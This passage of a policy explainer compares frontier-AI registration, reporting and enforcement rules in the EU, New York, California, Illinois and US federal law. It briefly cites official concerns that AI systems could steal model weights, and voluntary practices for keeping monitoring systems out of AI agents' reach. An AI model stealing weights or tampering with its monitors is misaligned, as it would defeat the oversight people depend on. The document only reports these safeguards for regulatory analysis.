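Under Article 52(6), the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. The article sets no date for the first publication. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect, neither the list nor an official count of the models notified or the providers that notified them appears to be public. Confidentiality could explain leaving training figures off the list, but it's hard to see how it would justify withholding the name of a model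 already on sale.

Without the list, nobody outside the Commission can notice that a model is missing from it. Companies that modify other developers' models could also use a published list to check which compute limit applies to them. If such a company can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, its own limit is a hundred times higher when the original has systemic risk. For now, it has to ask the original provider whether the model has systemic risk, or use the lower limit to be safe.

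### The database for high-risk systems is separate

Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act also provide for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, meaning applications for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. This database is separate from the list of models, and foundation models are not entered in it, whatever their size.

A company that trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and sells a recruitment tool built on that model must both notify the Commission of the model and register the tool in the database. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on someone else's model only has to register the system, unless it retrains the model so heavily that it becomes a model provider itself.

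The Omnibus is another source of confusion, because its "registration" changes concern the database. The 2025 proposal, which the Council of the European Union has published, included a lighter registration burden for providers that work in high-risk areas but have concluded that their own system is not high-risk because it does only narrow or procedural tasks. It also aimed to give the AI Office oversight of many more systems built on general-purpose models. Neither change affects the notification of a model. Legislators can change a proposal before adopting it, so a company registering a system should work from the consolidated Act.

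### Providers outside the EU and open-weight models

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, and the representative can file the notification through EU SEND. The provider must make this appointment before the model goes on the market, but the notification may be due earlier, before training. The provider should therefore either appoint the representative early or be ready to file the notification itself.

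A developer can stay outside the European rules only if it clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU market. Suppose an American company sells a model to a Canadian one, which builds it into an app and launches the app in Germany. If the American company had said nothing about Europe, the Commission would treat it as the model's provider. If its contract ruled out distribution and use in the EU, the Canadian company would become the provider and take on the duties, including any notification.

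Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove the duty to notify. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from drawing up technical documentation and appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. Even below 10^25 operations, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and the provider doesn't charge for it. A licence that limits the model to research, or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of users, doesn't qualify. All open-weight providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

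These rules make a successful Article 52(2) argument especially valuable to an open-weight developer. If the Commission accepts that a model has no systemic risk, the heavier duties should no longer apply and the open-source exemptions should become available.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission had no power to punish a provider that failed to notify. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined €15 million, and a group with sales of €2 billion could be fined €60 million.

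The 2026 regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, gives the Commission broad powers to inspect models. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access can match or exceed what the provider gives its own employees. It can also have independent experts do the testing and require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers did. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that evaluations can take place before release. If so, the dispute over unreleased models could first reach a court when a provider refuses such an inspection.

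In urgent cases, the Commission can stop a provider from making a model available even before opening formal proceedings. It must have preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. This power is the closest the EU system comes to a licence, though a provider can release a model unless the Commission acts to stop it.

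Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine, or from the end of the breach if it is a continuing one. Each request for information restarts the five years, normally up to a limit of ten years. A failure to notify is probably a continuing breach, so the five years would not start while the provider still hasn't notified the Commission.

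Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler, the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their heavier duties, so the AI Office evidently has its own working list of these providers.

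Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions dealt mainly with how companies prevent people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. A larger group of more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said this group included developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions.

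The Commission has not identified the companies that received requests, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak (2026) reports that they are in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received a request, and added that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Whether a company received a request therefore does not show whether it has complied with the rules. Companies that receive a request must reply. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

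By November the questions had become more specific. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a further request to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

It is not yet clear how well the notification duty works. The Commission mostly depends on providers to report their own compute, and a provider that underestimates it, by mistake or on purpose, won't appear in the notifications. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims. In spring 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was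 facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. An engineer who has seen the compute log may well be the person most likely to reveal a missing notification, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel.

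## Registering in New York and reporting in California and Illinois

New York's disclosure statement covers only the company, not any particular model, whereas a notification to the European Commission is mainly about a model's training compute. A developer can use much the same safety documents in New York, California and Illinois, but it has to deal with three agencies.

### Who needs a New York disclosure statement, and when

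Section 1428 of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act bans developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, even if only part of the work happens in the state. A large frontier developer must also have paid its share of the state's costs.

Because the ban covers development, a developer may need a statement long before it has a model to release. Suppose a retail group with $3 billion in revenue plans its first frontier model, and some of the research team works in Manhattan. Their work probably counts as development partly in New York, wherever the data centre is. The company becomes a frontier developer when training begins, so it should file before then. A developer with no staff or servers in the state probably also needs a statement once it opens a chatbot to New Yorkers or publishes weights they can download.

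The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose group first passes $500 million in revenue during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. The section has no grace period, and most companies don't close their annual accounts until weeks into the new year, so a developer whose December forecast is close to the threshold should have its statement ready before 1 January.

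The duty falls on the legal entity that trains the model. If two subsidiaries in the same group each train a frontier model, each appears to need its own statement, because the whole group's revenue counts for both. A company that buys a finished frontier model and only runs it seems to have no such duty, because the definitions that the New York State Senate publishes cover only those who train one.

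### What goes into the statement

Most of the statement is easy to fill in. Under the New York State Senate's text of section 1428, it includes every name the developer does business under, the addresses of its principal place of business and each of its New York offices, and three contacts, the first of whom takes questions from the office and other government bodies.

Listing the significant owners will usually take the most work. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, meaning the people or funds that actually hold the stake, whatever name is on the share register. It must also list everyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. A private laboratory might therefore have to name a dozen funds, including one that sold its 6% stake in 2023. If the developer or its parent is publicly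 traded, only owners of 50% or more must be listed, so a listed company without such an owner has nobody to name.

These two rules can conflict. A laboratory wholly owned by a listed group is itself closely held, which suggests the 5% rule, but its parent is publicly traded, which suggests the 50% rule. The laboratory must name its parent under either rule. It is less clear whether it must also name someone who owns 7% of the parent, and so indirectly 7% of the laboratory. The section adds to the uncertainty by referring several times to "such owner" without introducing the term. A developer in this position should ask the office before filing or include the names, since an extra name does little harm but a missing one could make the statement incomplete.

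### Filing and renewing

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. According to EconoTimes, DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, 52 days before the law takes effect. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, writes that the state would start requiring registration in November and enforcing the Act in January. Only the January date matches the statute. Section 1428 has no legal force until then, so a developer that files on 30 December is on time.

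On 21 September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. Under section 1429, the office can adopt regulations to carry out the Act. It may also consider extra reporting duties, such as requiring developers to send it the safety framework or more information after an incident. It does not appear to have adopted any regulations by early December, so a developer has to rely on the statute and the portal's form for the first filing.

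The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or a reported fact changes materially. A private laboratory that is raising money will probably have a change of investors well before the two years are up. If it files in December 2026 and a new investor takes 7% in March 2027, it should renew in March. That filing counts as a renewal under the section, so the next two-year deadline would seem to fall in March 2029, not December 2028.

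The section doesn't define "material" or say how many days a developer has to update the statement. A new head office or the departure of the main contact probably counts as material, since the state needs both details to reach the company. Oddly, a developer that sells a model may have to renew the statement even though it doesn't list models and every answer may stay the same.

### The shared fee and the public list

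The companies on the register pay for the office. The department divides the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the section doesn't give the basis for the division. The wording would allow equal shares, or shares based on revenue or number of models. If the office cost $6 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $600,000 each. If shares were based on revenue, a company with $600 million in sales would pay one five-hundredth as much as a company with $300 billion.

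Each company that doesn't register increases the share that the others pay, so registrants have a financial reason to point out a competitor that hasn't filed. They will be able to see who has filed on DIGIT's public list.

The published list can't include the three contacts, but the section has no such rule for owners, so the office may be free to publish their names. Journalists may also be able to request the disclosure statements. The Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's freedom-of-information law, but not disclosure statements. That law's general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy would still apply. A private developer that has promised an investor anonymity should discuss this with the investor before it files.

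### Penalties and who enforces them

The $1,000-a-day penalty for a missing disclosure statement also applies while a developer fails to correct false information in one. DIGIT must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing the penalty.

The attorney general must go to court to obtain the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a large developer risks these penalties if it breaks its own safety framework, leaves an incident unreported, says something false that the Act prohibits, or doesn't publish or transmit a document when the Act requires it to. Private citizens can't sue under the Act.

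A year without a disclosure statement would cost a developer $365,000 in daily penalties, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. If developers shared a $6 million budget equally, the unpaid fee would be larger than the penalties. But the developer could owe more, because a disclosure statement is arguably a document that the Act requires it to "transmit", in which case the attorney general could also sue over a missing one. Section 1428 appears to allow this, since its penalties are in addition to any others in the Act. A developer would reply that the legislature wrote a specific penalty for failing to register and is unlikely to have wanted a second one, equal to a thousand days of the first, for the same failure. No court has yet had to decide the question.

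Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. Besides its work on frontier developers, the unit will help enforce state laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that may harm children, and on intimate images made or altered with AI.

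According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act requires all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and it requires a good deal more of large ones. But the attorney general's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If a smaller one ignores its duties, the state would probably have to use section 63(12) of the Executive Law, an older and more general power to seek court orders against persistent illegality in business. The RAISE Act leaves such remedies in place.

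Summaries of the Act written before spring 2026 can be badly wrong about the penalties. One on JD Supra lists maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which come from an earlier version of the law.

### Registration, or a licence in all but name?

Section 1428 looks like a licensing rule because it bans unregistered development, requires a payment, and lets the office decide what the filing must contain.

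Nevertheless, the section doesn't work as a licence, because it sets no standard for frontier developers to meet, imposes no waiting period, and gives the office no decision to take. By contrast, a company that deals in cryptocurrency in New York needs a "BitLicense" from the same department, which can refuse, suspend or revoke it. Some registers are also stricter than this one. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration can suspend a food facility's registration if its products are likely to cause serious harm, and the facility then has to stop distributing food. DIGIT has no comparable power. The attorney general might get a court order against a company that persistently refused to register, but the company could comply by filing the form and paying its share.

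A court would probably not let DIGIT refuse to treat a statement as filed until it included the results of a model's biological-weapons tests. The section lists only identity, ownership and contacts, and the legislature dealt with extra safety reporting separately, in section 1429. The best argument that DIGIT has this power is the clause that a statement "shall contain all the information required by the office". If DIGIT did have it, a developer would be in breach while it disputed the demand, and the form would work much like a licence application.

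The version of New York's law that Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a memorandum issued with her signature, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act closer to California's law. It removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and added the registration duty. Section 1428 therefore doesn't stop a registered developer from going ahead with a model that its own tests show to be seriously dangerous.

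### California's published frameworks and transparency reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework, follow it, publish it on its website and review it at least once a year. The state can enforce the commitments in it. If the framework says that outside experts will have four weeks to test each new model, and the developer gives them one, it may have broken the law, even though nothing in SB 53 requires four weeks. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a commitment to "involve outside experts where appropriate" is much harder to break. The statute limits this by requiring developers to describe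 their approach in detail, but it doesn't define how much detail is enough.

A developer can also change the commitments in its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and its reasons. On the face of it, a company could shorten the testing period on 1 March, release a model on 10 March, and publish the change on 30 March. The public would learn of the weaker commitment 20 days after the model came out. A false statement about the framework is a separate violation.

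Transparency reports are less demanding. New York adopted California's list of required contents almost unchanged. Under the New York State Legislature's bill text, a report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its framework. Leading developers already publish long technical documents, known as system cards or model cards, with their releases, and these count as transparency reports if they contain the required information.

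A developer must publish a report with each new frontier model it deploys and each "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer largely decides what counts as substantial, because it has to explain in its framework how it makes that judgment. Two companies could therefore release similar updates, with only one publishing a report. A model that stays in-house needs no report, because the developer never deploys it.

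Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger to the authorities or their managers, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The RAISE Act has no equivalent, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

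The lack of a register matters less because a large developer that publishes no framework is already breaking California's law, and anyone can see that the framework is missing from its website. But California has no single official list, no record of owners and no named person to call. A company that trains a frontier model only for its own use and tells nobody could escape notice in either state.

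### Whether publication is enough

Brookings, a think tank, finds that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and that it holds competitors to the same requirements. If so, the law is useful mainly because it stops companies from quietly dropping their commitments and binds newcomers that never made any. New York's legislature gave a similar reason for its own Act, noting that not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information.

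John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three states. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A 2025 statute listing required safety tests would already look dated, whereas a duty to publish and follow a framework lets the tests change with the models. The weakness is that developers choose the tests, so a company can comply by setting itself low standards and meeting them.

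*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, with public bodies then verifying their claims. The report treats three early choices as especially important for California: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. It also concludes that the state needs better capacity for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

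The verification half is less developed. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk, but companies write the summaries about their own risks. Systematic public evidence will come slowly, because California's office doesn't have to begin publishing anonymised yearly figures on critical safety incidents until January 2027, and DIGIT doesn't have to begin until a year later. Those figures will count the incidents companies reported but won't measure how well companies follow their frameworks.

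In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a new system for independent safety audits of AI models and to explore further requirements for the most advanced developers, according to StateScoop. The order doesn't itself add an audit to a developer's duties under SB 53.

### Illinois and its audits

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires yearly audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. Registration starts in 2027 and must be renewed every year, more often than in New York. A developer that files in both states on 1 January 2027, and has nothing to update in the meantime, would renew in Illinois in January 2028 and in both states in January 2029.

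The audit checks whether a company does what it has written. For example, an outsider can read the promise of four weeks for outside testers but usually can't find out how long the testers had. An auditor inside the company can compare when testers got access with when managers approved the release, and can ask whether the person responsible for the framework had the authority to delay the launch.

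A company can pass an audit of its internal controls even if its model is unsafe. If its framework requires only a weak test and the company runs that test every time, its controls are working. The auditor may also not be independent, because a developer will presumably choose and pay its own, as companies do for their financial accounts. Few firms have the technical skill to understand a frontier model's tests without also having commercial ties to the handful of companies that need auditing. Developers have a year between registration and the audit duty to find an auditor, but they will all be looking at the same time.

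The Illinois audits could have their greatest effect in other states. Most developers will probably publish a single framework for all three states. If an Illinois auditor, whom the company pays, reports that the company broke its framework, the attorneys general of New York and California can use the published summary as the starting point for their own cases. That possibility may lead developers to write more cautious frameworks before 2028, or to fix problems before the audit.

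### The three states compared

| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must register | Large frontier developers, every two years | Nobody | Large frontier developers, every year |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; transparency reports | Safety framework; audit summary and redacted audit report |
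| What developers send to the state | Disclosure statement and risk summaries if large; incident reports from all frontier developers | Risk summaries if large; incident reports from all frontier developers | Disclosure statement and risk summaries if large; incident reports from all frontier developers |
| Receiving agency | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency Management Agency |
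| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Penalties | $1,000 a day for registration failures; up to $1 million for a first violation of other duties and $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalties |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue publishes no framework and releases two models without transparency reports. If a court counted these as three successive violations, the developer could owe at most $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. The $10 million total is 0.5% of its revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. A company found to have broken its own safety promises might well lose more money from departing customers than it pays in penalties.

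*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls some of the RAISE Act's provisions "a marked departure" from California's law, although the two laws share definitions. Registration is the obvious example, and New York's deadline for reporting incidents is also much shorter. DIGIT's power to make rules may matter more in the long run, because DIGIT could add reporting duties without a new statute, whereas in California only the Legislature can change who is covered. A developer that has built its compliance around SB 53 should therefore watch DIGIT's rulemaking more closely than the text of the Act.

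More states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and its examples include bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A second RAISE Act in New York is still a proposal and does not affect the filing due on 1 January. Hochul has also said that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems, according to Spangler. Requiring such safeguards would regulate how a developer builds and runs its systems, which the disclosure statement does not do.

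## Dealing with the United States federal government

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a company to register a foundation model, or to report one because of its training compute, so a developer that registers in New York and Illinois has no equivalent federal form to file. Such a reporting duty existed between late 2023 and January 2025, and bills in Congress would create a new one. The government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with the largest developers, but it also has some older powers it can use to stop a release.

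### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from American companies to check that industry can support national defence. On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September, BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that the reports be quarterly.

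The proposed rule covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any computing cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak takes about 101,000 of the H100 chips in the worked example above. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the government would have known who could train a frontier model within a month, even if they had no plans to. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS intended to survey their developers separately.

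Each quarter, a company would have emailed BIS a list of its covered activities, including any planned for the next six months. A company that decided in December to start a training run in May would have had to report it by 15 January. BIS would then have sent questions, with 30 days to answer, about:

- the training and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them
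- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous
- anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security.

A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. BIS expected to cover no more than 15 companies and estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

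The proposed federal rule was less clear than today's state laws about how to add up compute. It applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations, and its definition of training included both pre-training and post-training without saying whether to combine them. The model in the worked example exceeds 10^26 operations only if the two stages count together, as they do under the state laws, so its developer could have argued that neither run was large enough to report.

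President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The quarterly reports never began because BIS had not issued a final rule by then. But the power to demand them came from the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps that power in force.

### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department also has an AI centre that tests models under agreements with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. Under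 the agreements, developers still decide whether to release their models.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added the voluntary early access for national security agencies described at the start. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The order states that the relevant section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress). The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it. A developer outside the talks therefore had no official text it could check to see whether its model was covered.

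More practical guidance came on 16 October, when CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. The practices include limiting an agent's access to tools and networks and keeping monitoring systems out of its reach, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

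### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Microsoft, which also develops advanced models, is not among the six companies.

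The White House announced the first deadlines on 3 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to form their safety teams and hire auditors, a month before the deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. A signatory that will also need an Illinois audit in 2028 could avoid a second search by choosing a firm that meets that state's requirements too.

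Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force behind these deadlines. In early October, he promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January.

### Export controls and the release of GPT-5.6

Ten days after the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before supplying an item abroad, and US rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company would struggle to keep all foreign nationals off a public chatbot, which may explain why Americans lost access too. The loss was temporary, and in November Anthropic released a newer version, Fable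 5.2, to the public.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 model but limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

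The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. It says the government now decides what standard a leading model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It considers OpenAI's agreement to a limited release voluntary "in name only", because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The administration says the system is voluntary, as the June order states. On 19 September, Trump promised that the government "will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. The Accord partly supports this position, since it relies on auditors that the companies hire and its reported commitments don't include government approval of releases. The government also doesn't cause every delay. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own safety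 concerns.

While they lasted, the export controls came close to a licence in the strict sense for the two Anthropic models. The request to OpenAI did not, because the June order would not have made a full launch on 26 June illegal. The argument that OpenAI had no real choice is plausible, but it depends on an inference about the company's motives. Two cases in one month are also limited evidence of a system.

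The think tank makes a stronger case against the secrecy, one that would hold even if every decision so far had been sensible. It accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But without published rules, a developer can't know what standard its model has to meet, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring one company over another. The think tank points out that the government could even approve one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other.

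### What a developer has to do

The table separates legal duties from agreements.

| Federal measure | What it involves | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and 2024 proposed rule | Reports on large models and clusters | No; order revoked, rule never final |
| Testing agreements with CAISSI | Access to models before and after release | Entered into voluntarily |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Early access for national security agencies | No |
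| Practices of 16 October 2026 | Precautions in training and testing | No |
| White House Accord | Safety team and auditor by 31 December 2026 | No |
| Export controls | Licence to supply a controlled model | Yes, once the department imposes them |
| Federal Trade Commission subpoena | Documents or testimony | Yes, for the company that receives it |

In October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Lau and colleagues describe how it demanded documents about recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company that receives a subpoena must either comply or contest it.

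The FTC can also give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company that signed the Accord told customers it had an independent auditor when it didn't, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive business practice. A company should therefore record what it has promised the government and who is responsible for each promise, even where no statute requires this.

Promises that companies make together carry an antitrust risk. In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown in AI development. The suit predates the Accord and concerns the companies' earlier pledges, but a signatory would be wise to have antitrust lawyers review any joint commitment.

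### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for federal registration is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model anywhere in the country without a current disclosure statement.

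The statement is nearly identical to New York's, including the rules on 5% and 50% owners and the three contacts. The developer would file it with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, pay a fee and renew it every year. The penalty for not having one would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Unlike New York's law, the bill would give a newly covered company 90 days to file.

The bill uses the same 10^26 threshold for models as the states but a different test for companies. A large frontier developer would be one whose group, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The two tests can give opposite results:

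- A retail group with $3 billion in annual revenue that has spent $400 million on its first frontier model is large in New York but wouldn't be under the federal bill.
- A laboratory that has spent $2 billion and earns $30 million a year would be large under the federal bill, because its revenue over three years is $90 million, but isn't in New York.

The federal test better identifies companies that are serious about building advanced models, but it still misses a laboratory with no sales.

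Registration is a small part of the bill. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and, normally every three months, summarize the risks from their internal use of models. If they redacted a published document, they would have to send the government the full version.

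A third tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the 36 months. Each would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. This goes further than the Illinois audit of internal controls.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it based on new findings. The developer would get a hearing and access to the evidence, and could challenge a final order in federal court. The executive branch could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Export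 controls imposed for that reason would be unenforceable, though the department might still be able to impose them for another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

### Other federal proposals

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Representative Don Beyer, focuses more on informing the public. It would require the FTC to write rules under which companies submit information about each foundation model and publish some of it. The information includes the sources of the training data, the model's purposes and known limitations, its test results, and the computing power used to train and run it.

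The bill would cover a company if its model met any one of four conditions: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or strong performance at tasks that could pose a significant risk. It would therefore cover the 8-billion-parameter model with 50 million users. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill exempts fully open-source models.

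Anthropic circulated a third proposal to a few congressional offices in October. The draft would require evaluators rather than developers to register with the Commerce Department. The evaluators would assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department would need a federal court order to block a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could issue the order itself. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds and the language on state laws.

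| | FRONTIER Act | AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers or files | Frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Companies whose models meet any of four conditions | Independent evaluators |
| Receiving agency | Commerce Department | FTC | Commerce Department |
| Power to stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | None | Federal court, at the department's request |
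| Effect on state AI laws | Overrides some | No provision | Overrides some |
| Status, December 2026 | Proposed | Proposed | Unofficial draft |

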